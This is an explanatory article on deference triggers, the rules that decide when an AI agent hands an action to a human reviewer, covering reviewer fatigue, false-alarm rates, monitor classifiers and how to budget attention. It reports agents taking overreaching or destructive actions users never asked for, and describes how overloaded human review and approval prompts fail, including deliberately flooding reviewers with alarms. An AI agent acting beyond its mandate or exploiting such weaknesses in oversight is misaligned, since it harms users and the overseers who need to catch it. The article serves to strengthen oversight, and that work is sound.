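# Designing deference triggers when human attention is limited

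## What a deference trigger is and why attention limits it

A deference trigger is a rule that determines when an AI system hands a decision to a person instead of acting on its own. The rule matters most for AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that work through a task in many steps and can run commands, send emails or buy things. An agent that waits for approval at every step saves its owner little work, but one that never waits can delete a production database before anyone looks. In most deployments, the agent handles routine steps alone and the trigger picks out the steps that a person should see.

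In papers published in 1957 and 1970, C. K. Chow worked out when a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, should decline to answer, and how its error rate falls as it declines more often. In *Classification with Reject Option*, Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025) trace most later work on this "reject option" to those papers. Chow's theory assigns the same penalty to every rejection. That is reasonable if someone competent will work through the rejected cases, but not if they go to a person who already has hundreds waiting.

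Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, treats a supervisor's attention as a scarce resource, since one person may be able to follow one agent in detail but not hundreds. A rule for handing over cases therefore has to weigh the delay and attention each interruption takes against the risk of an irreversible error. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, use the term "oversight saturation" for when agents outpace their overseers. Overseers start approving by reflex, and this can go unnoticed long before any particular failure slips through. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes evidence of this fatigue from a study of 1,053 paid testers, who blocked about 17% of planted dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

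### The parts of a trigger

A trigger has four parts: a score, a threshold, a human reviewer and a fallback action.

The score is a number that the system computes for each case, meaning each action or decision it could take alone or hand over. The oldest kind of score measures uncertainty. Suppose a classifier gives an invoice a 55% chance of being genuine and a 45% chance of being forged. Chow's rule sends the invoice to a person if the higher probability, 55%, is below a fixed threshold *t*.

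A trigger based only on a model's uncertainty can miss unfamiliar cases, because a model can be confident about a kind of input that its training data hardly contained. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) therefore separates ambiguity rejection, for cases near the border between two answers, from novelty rejection, for cases unlike anything the model learned from. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues do both with conformal prediction, which compares a new case with past ones and returns every answer it can't rule out at a chosen error level. For a yes-or-no question, the system gives its answer if only one remains. It abstains if both remain, because the case is ambiguous, or if neither does, because the case is novel.

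Agents also need a score for estimated risk, because an agent can be quite sure that a command will run and the command can still wipe a disk. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) gives each action of a coding agent a risk score from 0 to 100 and assigns penalty points to mistakes. The penalty is 1 point for stopping a safe action, 5 for letting through an action that needed approval, and 50 for letting through one that should never run. Stopping an action that should never run also adds 1 point, so if an action must be either safe or of this worst kind, interrupting breaks even when the chance of the worst kind is 2% (0.02 × 50 = 1). On Turan's 125 test actions, which lean heavily towards hard cases, the policy with the lowest penalty sent nearly everything to the human. Penalties that look sensible for a single action can produce more requests than a reviewer can handle when a system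 applies them ten thousand times a day.

The threshold is the score at which the system stops. Practical rules often add fixed conditions to it. The rule in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) hands a case over if the estimated chance of success is below a confidence threshold, if the action is irreversible, or if its cost exceeds a spending limit. The last two conditions apply however confident the system is. None of the conditions depends on how busy the reviewer is, although the reviewer's workload matters. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model several agents that share one person. Each agent can search for a missing piece of information, ask for it, or carry on with work that does not depend on it. An agent with other work to do can gain by asking early, because the answer may arrive while it keeps working. The question the person should answer first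 depends on all the questions waiting, so no ranking that scores each agent separately is optimal.

The reviewer is part of the mechanism and makes errors too. In Turan's model, the reviewer's error rate depends on the trigger, because each extra case it sends reduces the care the reviewer can give the next. Reviewers also need the power to act on what they find, and Reid and colleagues list what this requires, including the ability to pause a workflow, revoke access and roll back staged actions.

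The fallback action is what the system does when it needs a human decision and none is available. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, that has all four parts. A second model, the classifier, checks each action that could do real damage and gives a yes-or-no verdict on blocking it, so scoring the action and applying the threshold happen in one step. When an action is blocked, the agent receives the refusal and looks for a safer route. The system stops and asks the user only after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. If it is running with no user present, it shuts the process down instead.

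### True alarms, false alarms and a running example

An alarm is a case that the trigger has flagged for human review (many sources say "alert"). The alarm is true if the case is harmful and false if it is harmless. A miss is a harmful case that raises no alarm. The detection rate is the share of harmful cases that the trigger flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful. Precision is the share of alarms that are true, so it determines how often a reviewer who looks carefully will find a harmful case.

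These definitions assume that somebody can say which cases are harmful. For agent actions, that depends partly on an organisation's standards, so some alarms that one organisation counts as false would be justified at another. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions in the roles of a cautious, a pragmatic and a compliance-minded reviewer. Agreement among the three was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 of the actions safe, and the cautious one labelled 45 safe.

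Every later section uses the following example, whose figures are invented and round to keep the arithmetic easy. A system handles 10,000 cases a day, of which 10 are harmful. Its designer can choose a loose or a strict threshold. Reviewers catch 90% of the harmful cases sent to them when they get about 100 alarms a day, and 20% when they get about 500.

| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
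| True alarms a day | 9 | 7 |
| False alarms a day | 500 | 93 |
| Precision | 1.8% | 7% |
| Share of true alarms that reviewers catch | 20% | 90% |
| Harmful cases caught | 1.8 | 6.3 |
| Harmful cases that no human sees | 1 | 3 |

The loose threshold flags 9 of the 10 harmful cases each day, and the strict threshold flags 7. But reviewers catch only 20% of the harmful cases flagged under the loose threshold, compared with 90% under the strict one, so they catch 9 × 0.2 = 1.8 a day with the loose threshold and 7 × 0.9 = 6.3 with the strict one. They see the other flagged harmful cases but let them through, which amounts to 7.2 a day under the loose threshold and 0.7 under the strict one. The strict threshold also leaves 3 harmful cases a day unflagged, and better reviewing can't catch those because no reviewer sees them.

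At 509 alarms a day, reviewers would have to catch 70% of the harmful cases (6.3 ÷ 9) for the loose threshold to match the stricter one. If they catch more, the loose threshold is safer. A designer can't know which threshold is safer without measuring how the catch rate falls as alarms increase.

Turan makes the same point by comparing a guard that sends a person five actions a day with one that sends five hundred, which Turan expects most people would call safer. In Turan's simulation on the 125 actions, the reviewer makes no mistakes up to a set capacity, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further case, down to 20%. With a capacity of 50 cases, sending the reviewer every action let through 39% of the dangerous ones, while sending 72% of all actions let through 22%. Turan acknowledges that the direction of this result follows from the assumed fatigue, and the fatigue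 curve is not fitted to real people.

### Why most alarms are false

The loose threshold's precision is only 1.8% mainly because harmful cases are rare, not because the detector is particularly bad. It flags 90% of harmful cases and only 5% of harmless ones, but there are 999 harmless cases for every harmful one. In 10,000 cases, it therefore raises 9 true alarms and about 500 false ones.

In August 2000 Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, set out this argument for software that watches computer networks for break-ins. The paper begins with a medical test that is 99% accurate for the sick and the healthy alike, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. Most people guess far higher because they ignore how rare the disease is, and that mistake is the base-rate fallacy. For any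 detector, Bayes' theorem gives

precision = *bD* / (*bD* + (1 − *b*)*F*),

where *b* is the base rate, *D* the detection rate and *F* the false alarm rate. When *b* is tiny, the term with *F* dominates.

Axelsson then imagined a small installation with a few dozen users, 100,000 events a day and two intrusions. With perfect detection and one false alarm per 100,000 harmless events, two alarms in three are true. Lowering the detection rate to 70% cuts precision only to 58%. Raising the false alarm rate to one in a thousand produces 100 false alarms a day and cuts precision to about 2%, "by which time no one will care less when the alarm goes off". So the limiting factor for such a system is its false alarm rate. The same is true of the running example. A loose threshold that found all 10 harmful cases would still have a precision of only 2%, whereas halving its false alarms would nearly double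 precision, to 3.5%.

The arithmetic is beyond dispute, but the claim about people was weaker at the time. Axelsson knew of no experiments on how many false alarms a security officer will tolerate, and relied on studies of operators in power stations and paper mills. The traffic figures were also educated guesses. But practitioners kept running into the problem. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, finds that the fallacy is still in effect two decades later and that the field has no clear understanding of how low a "low" false alarm rate has to be. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for malicious commands that produced far more false positives than its builders expected. They worked out afterwards that the base rate was the reason.

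They conclude, contrary to Axelsson, that it is better to generate extra false alarms and have analysts sift through them than to tighten the model and miss a real attack. This is good advice if the analysts stay alert under the load. In the running example, it holds only above the 70% mark.

Better classifiers reduce the problem but don't remove it. Claude Code's classifier works in two stages, a fast filter and then a slower check of whatever the filter flags. On 10,000 real actions by its own staff, Anthropic measured a false alarm rate of 8.5% for the filter alone and 0.4% for both stages together. The two stages also missed 17% of 52 real overreaching actions, though this is a small sample. At the running example's base rate, the filter alone would raise about 850 false alarms a day at a precision near 1%. Both stages together would raise about 40 false alarms and 8 true ones a day,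 still a ratio of five to one.

Published test scores tend to hide this problem because, as *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out, benchmark designers set the share of harmful cases far above that in any deployed system, which raises precision. On a test set that was half harmful, the loose threshold would have a precision of 95%. It makes more sense to base the threshold on how many alarms reviewers can judge. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) defines the task as choosing the threshold with the highest detection rate that keeps the false alarm rate within a budget. If reviewers can judge about 100 alarms a day and the system handles 9,990 harmless cases a day, the false alarm rate can be at most about 1%. The strict threshold, at 0.93%, is just within that limit.

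### Two losses and four families of method

A designer can lose a harmful case in two ways, and reducing one tends to increase the other. The first is desensitization, where a reviewer becomes less likely to catch a harmful case after many false alarms, whether those come from a careless threshold or from someone trying to wear the reviewer out. The second is the suppressed alarm, where a measure meant to spare the reviewer keeps a harmful case from reaching any human. If a limit of 100 alarms a day forces a designer to switch from the loose threshold to the strict one, the switch suppresses 2 harmful cases a day (the tenth harmful case goes unflagged under either threshold), but the reviewer catches 4.5 more. Because the team has a record of the catches but not of the suppressed cases, it can keep tightening its trigger for months and see only the improvement.

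Four kinds of method try to improve that tradeoff. Learned deferral under capacity limits trains the system to choose, case by case, between its own decision and a human's. It applies a penalty to each handover for the reviewer time it uses, set by the "shadow price" that *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) derives from the capacity limit. Alarm caps fix the number of alarms first, then set the threshold to match. *LEASH* (2026) similarly sets its thresholds so that a chosen fraction of tasks passes from a weaker agent to a stronger one. Grouping presents related alarms to the reviewer as a single decision, similar to the batch review that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes among its forms of human oversight. Tiers with a screener place an automated check between the trigger and the reviewer,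 so people spend their time on the alarms the check could not clear but never see the ones it cleared by mistake.

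## Measuring how many cases a reviewer can judge well

The running example assumes that reviewers catch 90% of harmful cases at 100 alarms a day and 20% at 500. In a real deployment, somebody has to measure these rates because they determine the attention budget, which is the number of cases reviewers can judge carefully in a given period. The remedy depends on why the catch rate falls. If reviewers are tired after hours of similar decisions, a break helps. If they have learned that alarms are almost always false, they will approve just as readily when rested, so the trigger needs higher precision. If a backlog leaves them too little time for each case, only more reviewers or fewer alarms will help.

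### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

The most direct evidence about agent approvals comes from an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a prepared workspace. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Claude Code asked them to approve commands as it worked, and partway through each session one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

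The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 sessions (13.6%). Claude Code's automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89.0%), including 800 that testers approved. Testers refused 6 commands that the check allowed, so adding their refusals to the check's would have raised the share caught to 89.6%.

The check caught dangerous commands at a steady rate throughout a session, while the testers' rate fell from about 17% to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may explain that drop, but it can account for at most those 12 points, because testers who had barely started still approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. They may have been used to clicking through prompts at work, not understood the command, or not cared about a workspace that wasn't theirs. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

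It also can't give a curve for any one reviewer. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who had already answered 50 prompts may simply have been the fastest clickers. Anthropic does not report whether it randomized when the command appeared. The company was also testing its own product, on the kind of commands its check is meant to block. So 13.6% is a poor estimate of how a developer would treat a command aimed at their own production database.

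Anthropic's data from real use show a difference in the same direction. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. The comparison is limited because a model graded the sessions, and people who choose manual approval may do different work from people who don't.

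### Approval rates and ways around the prompt

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. We can't infer much about their attention from this figure alone. In the running example, only one case in a thousand is harmful, so a perfect reviewer who saw every case would approve 99.9% of them. Claude Code's users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents to them, which is more informative. Many of those rejections probably concern taste or scope rather than danger, but they show that people will read and push back when the question seems worth it.

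Users also avoid permission prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had hand-written an allow-rule, which lets certain shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic counts 5% who allow every shell command and another 43% who allow an interpreter such as Python, which can run almost anything. The share with an allow-rule was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts.

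*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which gives evidence from outside the company, examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts a session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. It might show a command to run a script, for example, but not what the script would do to the user's files. These are all reports of trouble, so they can't show how often automatic approval ends badly.

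The catch rate on answered prompts is not enough to measure capacity, because it leaves out cases that an allow-rule approves without review. If a team's most impatient reviewers switch to allow-rules, the catch rate on the remaining prompts could even go up, although the team has lost the few dangerous commands that those reviewers would still have stopped. Cases that skip review should therefore be included with a catch rate of zero. A tool also should not turn a run of approvals into a standing permission by itself, since repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) concludes from a study of software practitioners.

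### The low-prevalence effect

People miss rare things more often than common ones, even when both are equally visible. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and most of the evidence comes from visual search tasks, such as looking for a weapon in an X-ray of a bag or a letter T among Ls. In the best-known experiment, by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

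Experts show the same effect in their real jobs. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital screening service. They spread the cases over nine months so that cancer would not become noticeably more common. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher share of the cancers in daily practice than in that session.

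Signal detection theory, a standard account of yes-or-no judgements, separates two ways this could happen. Sensitivity, written *d*′, is how far apart harmful and harmless cases look to the reviewer, in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is how suspicious a case has to look before the reviewer stops it. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution,

catch rate = Φ(*d*′/2 − *c*) and rate of wrongly stopped cases = Φ(−*d*′/2 − *c*).

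A reviewer with *d*′ = 3 and *c* = 0.02 catches 93% of harmful cases and wrongly stops about 6% of harmless ones. If *c* drifts up to 0.98, the reviewer can still tell harmful cases from harmless ones equally well but requires more evidence before stopping a case, and so catches 70% of harmful cases and wrongly stops 0.7% of harmless ones.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets became rare, the criterion moved by an average of 1.8 standard deviations towards answering "nothing there", and sensitivity did not reliably change. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so publication bias may have inflated the average. Most of the experiments used a prevalence between 2% and 5%. The running example's thresholds fall just outside that range, with a precision of 7% at the strict threshold and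 1.8% at the loose one.

If reviewers have raised their criterion, extra training in what harmful cases look like will do little, because they can already recognize them. The criterion rose more in experiments that told people after every trial whether they had been right, presumably because the feedback usually confirmed that there had been nothing to find. A review tool that confirms each harmless approval could have the same effect. Summary feedback at the end of a block of trials did not enlarge the shift, though all of that evidence comes from a single publication.

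The effect is hard to remove. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including slower responses and two people searching together, and only one improved detection. That remedy, short bursts in which targets were common and people got feedback, also raised false alarms.

Tiredness and expectation are harder to separate than they appear in signal detection theory. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people each search 1,420 displays for a T that appeared in either 10% or 50% of them. After a quarter of the searches, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about the task. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect, although the researchers think rarity probably also has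 some direct effect. If they are right, part of what looks like a learned expectation is boredom, and a change of task might relieve it.

Nobody has run Wolfe's experiment on agent approvals, but one study gives a rough contrast with Anthropic's 13.6%. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. The 34 people who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions. These made up 39% of the actions they saw, whereas each of Anthropic's testers saw one bad action per session. The people, tasks and definitions of a bad action also differed, so the gap can't be attributed to prevalence alone.

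Results from another group in Yan's study are a reason not to rely too heavily on prevalence. For these 44 people, a model cleared the safest actions, leaving 10 prompts, 7 of which were overreach. They blocked 53.9% of the overreach, no better than the people with 18 prompts. Some of their approvals reflected disagreement rather than inattention. For example, 84% of them approved a phone call to the airport that nobody had asked for, but that many users might have welcomed. Measuring capacity therefore requires test cases that every competent reviewer would stop. It also requires measuring what reviewers do rather than asking how much control they feel they have, because participants reported high control under all three designs that Yan compared, including one where much less overreach was blocked.

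### When false alarms do and don't breed neglect

People respond to an alarm late or not at all once it has been wrong too often. This is the "cry wolf" effect, and it is separate from the low-prevalence effect, which concerns rare targets. One false alarm can be enough to delay the next response. In *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles*, drivers who had received a false warning were slower to move over for the next one than drivers who had received only true warnings, and a second false warning made no further difference.

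Researchers filmed 551 hours of care by 38 nurses in a children's hospital. Monitor alarms sounded 11,745 times, and 50 of them called for action, a precision of 0.4%. The adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes, according to a news item in Becker's Hospital Review. For alarms that signalled a lethal heart rhythm, nurses took 1.2 minutes, according to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*. The nurses had learned which alarms to hurry for, but this only works if the dangerous alarms sound different. Response times also grew by 15% with each hour of a shift, a sign of tiredness, although the researchers suspected that long-term exposure to useless alarms might matter more than recent exposure.

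Some studies have looked for the cry-wolf effect and not found it. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined 497 warnings that two aircraft might come too close. Although 47% were false, controllers at facilities with more false warnings did not ignore true ones more often or respond to them later. These controllers differed from someone approving an agent's commands in that more than half of their warnings were true, and they often acted before the warning came, so they were evidently following the traffic themselves. A reviewer who opens a queue of agent actions usually knows only what the alarm displays.

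The largest clinical study had mixed results. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analysed about 1.3 million care reminders and 330,000 drug alerts sent to 112 clinicians. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per patient visit. Acceptance also fell by 10% for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. But acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not generally decline over the following months. Only acceptance of a flu vaccination reminder peaked early and then dropped, probably because patients were getting vaccinated elsewhere.

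Ancker and colleagues conclude that clinicians were overloaded with uninformative alerts, not desensitized to any particular one. They may be right, but these clinicians were already accepting only about a fifth of reminders and under 1% of drug alerts when the new ones arrived, so their responsiveness may have had little room to fall. In another study they cite, responses to an alert about recruiting patients for a trial did fall, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Acceptance is also not the same as good judgement, since clinicians were right to ignore many alerts.

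### Time pressure from a backlog

Ancker and colleagues found no link between acceptance and the number of patients a clinician saw in a year. Backlogs may still do harm, because a yearly total can't show whether twelve alerts arrived in the same ten minutes, and the researchers had no data on time pressure. In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) recorded 396,011 monitor alarms at three Swedish hospitals. Staff confirmed high-severity alarms in a median of 11 seconds and low-severity ones in 132. More frequent alarms mainly delayed responses to the low-severity ones. About 5 more alarms an hour slowed the response to a low-severity alarm by one second, while it took 128 more to slow the response to a high-severity alarm by the same amount. However, confirming an alarm is much less work than judging whether a command will destroy data,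 so these figures are weak evidence about accuracy.

Arithmetic is a better guide to the time limit. Suppose a team has eight reviewer-hours a day. At 100 alarms each case gets 4.8 minutes, and at 500 it gets 58 seconds. If a careful judgement takes five minutes, the team can make 96 a day, however alert its reviewers are. A designer can measure how long a careful judgement takes by letting reviewers work through cases with no queue behind them. People will go much faster if nothing stops them. In Yan's study, the participants who approved every action spent about 142 seconds on 18 decisions, or 8 seconds each.

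### Turning a measured curve into a budget

The designer mixes seeded tests, which are harmless imitations of harmful cases, into the real alarms at several daily loads and records the share *r*(*n*) that reviewers catch at *n* alarms a day. The designer then multiplies *r*(*n*) by *H*(*n*), the number of harmful cases that the trigger would send at that load. The attention budget is the *n* that makes *H*(*n*) × *r*(*n*) largest. The table shows two more loads for the running example.

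| Alarms a day | Harmful cases among them | Precision | Catch rate | Harmful cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.5 | 11% | 92% | 5.1 |
| 100 | 7 | 7% | 90% | 6.3 |
| 200 | 8 | 4% | 60% | 4.8 |
| 500 | 9 | 1.8% | 20% | 1.8 |

The budget is about 100 alarms a day. Going from 50 to 100 sends reviewers 27% more harmful cases and lowers the catch rate by 2%. Going from 100 to 200 sends them 14% more but lowers the catch rate by a third. In general, sending more alarms is worthwhile as long as the number of harmful cases reaching reviewers grows by a larger factor than the catch rate shrinks. The number of harmful cases caught could peak between the loads tested, so a careful designer would also test 75 and 150.

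The measurement does not have to be very precise. For 200 alarms a day to match 100, reviewers would have to catch 79% of harmful cases (6.3 ÷ 8). If they catch 24 of 40 seeded tests at that load, the 95% interval runs from about 45% to 75%, which excludes 79%. At two tests a day, the 40 tests take 20 days.

Planting tests faster would bias the result. Five tests a day among 100 alarms would raise the share of alarms worth stopping from 7% to about 11%, and reviewers who find more will look harder. Evans and colleagues took nine months over their 100 cases for this reason. Trying 500 alarms a day on live traffic is also a bad idea, because reviewers would miss real harmful cases while the team was learning how poorly they judge at that volume. Replaying old cases avoids that harm, but reviewers who know that nothing is at stake may behave like Anthropic's testers.

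The budget depends on working conditions as well as on the reviewers. In the table, precision falls as the load rises, so the catch rate reflects both the workload and how often reviewers expect an alarm to be true. A better detector that sent 200 alarms at a precision of 10% might get a catch rate well above 60%, and the team would have to measure the budget again. To find out why reviewers miss cases, the team can record how long the reviewer has gone without a break, how many recent alarms were true, and how many cases were waiting at each seeded test. If catches decline through the shift while precision and queue length hold steady, the reviewers are tiring. If catches decline on days with a long queue but not late in a quiet shift, the reviewers have too little time. The mathematical models of fatigue that some deferral rules use need the same data.

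### Protecting capacity with rotation and separate roles

A budget measured under current working conditions can rise if those conditions improve. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend enforced breaks, shifts that spread high-stakes oversight over several people, and rotation between tasks or between working with and without AI. Working without AI is meant to preserve reviewing skill, since someone who never does the job loses the ability to spot when an agent does it badly.

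They give no effect sizes, so a team has to test these measures on its own reviewers. The nurses' response times suggest how much shorter shifts could help. If a 15% increase each hour compounded, responses would take about 1.7 times as long after four hours as at the start, and about three times as long after eight. However, response time doesn't measure accuracy, and the incoming reviewer needs time to catch up after every handover. A fresh reviewer also wouldn't help much if the problem is a learned expectation, because the next person on the rota has learned it too.

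Role separation addresses a different weakness, the reviewer's incentive to approve. Mitchell and colleagues argue that a person who oversees an agent should not also benefit from its output being approved. Most users of coding agents do benefit, because they want the task finished and each refusal delays it. A separate reviewer has no such reason to approve, provided the employer doesn't reward the number of cases cleared. But a separate reviewer knows less about what the user wanted, so each judgement may take longer and the budget in cases per day may shrink.

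With a second team of reviewers, an organisation could have both teams read every alarm or divide the alarms between them. Double reading has some support from medicine. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test images among the real ones did not improve detection over having two people screen. In the running example, if each team catches 90% of harmful cases and both independently read the same 100 alarms, together they would catch 99% of the 7 harmful cases, or 6.9 a day. If they split 200 alarms and each still caught 90%, they would catch 7.2 of 8. But splitting catches more only while each team's catch rate stays above about 87%, and at 200 alarms precision drops to 4%, which gives each team fewer true alarms to keep it alert. The 99% is also optimistic, because two people who see the same misleading prompt are likely to make the same mistake. Seeded tests under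 both arrangements would show which catches more.

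## Choosing which cases to send when capacity is fixed

The attention budget sets how many cases reviewers see, about 100 a day in the running example, but not which ones. The strict threshold sends the cases with the highest suspicion scores. That is the best choice only if all harmful cases do the same amount of harm and reviewers are equally good at spotting each kind.

### The learning-to-defer objective

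Researchers usually call learned deferral "learning to defer". Madras and colleagues proposed it in 2018 because rules like Chow's use only the system's confidence and don't account for how well the person performs, according to *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024).

Write *x* for what the system knows about a case, *y* for the correct decision, *h* for the system's decision and *m* for the reviewer's. The trigger *r* is 0 if the system decides and 1 if it hands the case over. Training looks for the *h* and *r* that minimize

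expected error rate = P(*r* = 0 and *h* ≠ *y*) + P(*r* = 1 and *m* ≠ *y*).

The total number of mistakes is the system's mistakes on the cases it keeps plus the reviewer's mistakes on the cases it hands over. The best trigger therefore hands over a case when the reviewer is more likely than the system to be right, that is, when P(*m* = *y* | *x*) > P(*h* = *y* | *x*), where *m* is the reviewer's answer, *h* is the system's answer, and *y* is the correct answer for case *x*.

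Suppose the system is 55% sure about one invoice and 95% sure about another. Chow's rule with a threshold of 80% sends the first to a reviewer and keeps the second. If reviewers get only 50% of invoices like the first right but 99% of those like the second, learning to defer sends the second and keeps the first.

This rule doesn't limit how many cases go to the reviewer. If a reviewer is slightly better than the system on every case, the reviewer gets all 10,000 cases a day.

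### Putting a price on reviewer time

In *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, Wu, Kher and Smyth add the limit. They use "agent" for anyone who can take a case, whether a person or a model. Agent *a* has an expected reward *μₐ*(*x*) on case *x*, such as its chance of being right, and must take a fixed share *αₐ* of all cases in the long run. Their theorem is that there are constants *λₐ*, one for each agent, such that the best policy gives each case to the agent with the highest

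*μₐ*(*x*) − *λₐ*.

The constant *λₐ* is agent *a*'s shadow price. To see why the theorem holds, suppose we subtract *λₐ* from the reward for each case agent *a* takes. The adjusted total is a sum over separate cases, so assigning each case to the agent with the highest adjusted reward maximizes the total. The shadow prices are set so that this rule gives every agent exactly its share. Any other policy with the same shares has the same amount subtracted, so it can't earn a higher reward.

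With one reviewer and one system, the total reward is what the system would earn by deciding every case itself, plus the reviewer's advantage on each case the system hands over. The first part is fixed, so the best use of 100 review slots is the 100 cases where the reviewer's advantage is largest. If the system sent a case with an advantage of 0.1 and kept one with an advantage of 0.3, swapping them would gain 0.2 and take no extra reviewer time. The trigger is still a threshold, as in Chow's rule, but it applies to the reviewer's advantage instead of the system's doubt, and the capacity determines how high it is.

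The theorem assigns each agent an exact share of cases, even if the reviewer must take some that the system would judge better than the reviewer would. A deference trigger needs only an upper limit on the reviewer's share. When reviewers have slots to spare, the limit has no effect and the unconstrained rule applies.

### Why suspicion alone gives the wrong ranking

Case A is 2% likely to be harmful, and the loss if it is harmful is 1,000. Case B is 40% likely to be harmful, with a loss of 10. Without review, the system would let both through. A reviewer catches 90% of harmful cases of either kind, so reviewing A saves 0.02 × 1,000 × 0.9 = 18 on average, and reviewing B saves 0.4 × 10 × 0.9 = 3.6. At a shadow price of 5, only A goes to the reviewer, although B is twenty times as likely to be harmful.

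B also comes first if we count errors instead of losses. Suppose the reviewer wrongly stops 6% of harmless cases. On A, the system lets the case through and is right 98% of the time, while the reviewer is right 94% of the time, so the unconstrained rule leaves A with the system. On B, the system is right 60% of the time and the reviewer 92%, so the rule sends B to the reviewer.

The saving from a review also depends on what the system could do by itself. If blocking a harmless action caused a loss of only 3, the system could block both cases, with an expected loss of 2.94 for A and 1.80 for B. Even a perfect reviewer could save no more than that, so neither case would justify a slot if each slot must save at least 5. A case needs a person when allowing the action and blocking it both carry a high expected loss.

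The price comes from the budget and from the other cases competing for it. Suppose the running example's 10,000 daily cases fall into four kinds:

| Kind of case | Cases a day | Harmful among them | Loss per harmful case | Saving per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like case B | 10 | 4 (40%) | 10 | 3.6 |
| Mildly suspicious, small loss | 90 | 3 (3.3%) | 10 | 0.3 |
| Like case A | 100 | 2 (2%) | 1,000 | 18 |
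| Everything else | 9,800 | 1 (0.01%) | 10 | 0.001 |

Ranking by suspicion fills the 100 slots with the first two kinds. Reviewers see 7 harmful cases, as they do under the strict threshold, and save 7 × 0.9 × 10 = 63 a day. Ranking by expected saving fills the slots with cases like A. Reviewers see 2 harmful cases but save 2 × 0.9 × 1,000 = 1,800 a day. Any cutoff between 3.6 and 18 on the expected saving per case selects the same cases.

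Ranking by saving raises the number of harmful cases that no human sees from 3 a day to 8, all of them cases where a miss does less harm. It also lowers precision from 7% to 2%, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. If reviewers' catch rate on cases like A fell below 25%, the saving per review would drop below 5. The designer should therefore measure the catch rate on the mix of cases that the new ranking sends, because a rate measured under the old ranking may be too high.

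### Keeping to the limit as cases arrive

A live system has to decide on each case before it has seen the rest of the day's, and it knows neither the rewards nor the prices in advance. Wu and colleagues learn the rewards from outcomes and replace each price with a running counter, which they call a virtual queue. After each case, agent *a*'s counter changes to

*Qₐ* ← max(0, *Qₐ* + *Iₐ* − *αₐ*),

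where *Iₐ* is 1 if the agent got the case and 0 if not. The next case goes to the agent with the highest *μₐ*(*x*) − *ηQₐ*, so an agent that has recently had more than its share becomes more expensive. The setting *η* controls how strongly the counter affects the choice. The counter records past assignments only, so it doesn't show how many cases are still waiting for a reviewer.

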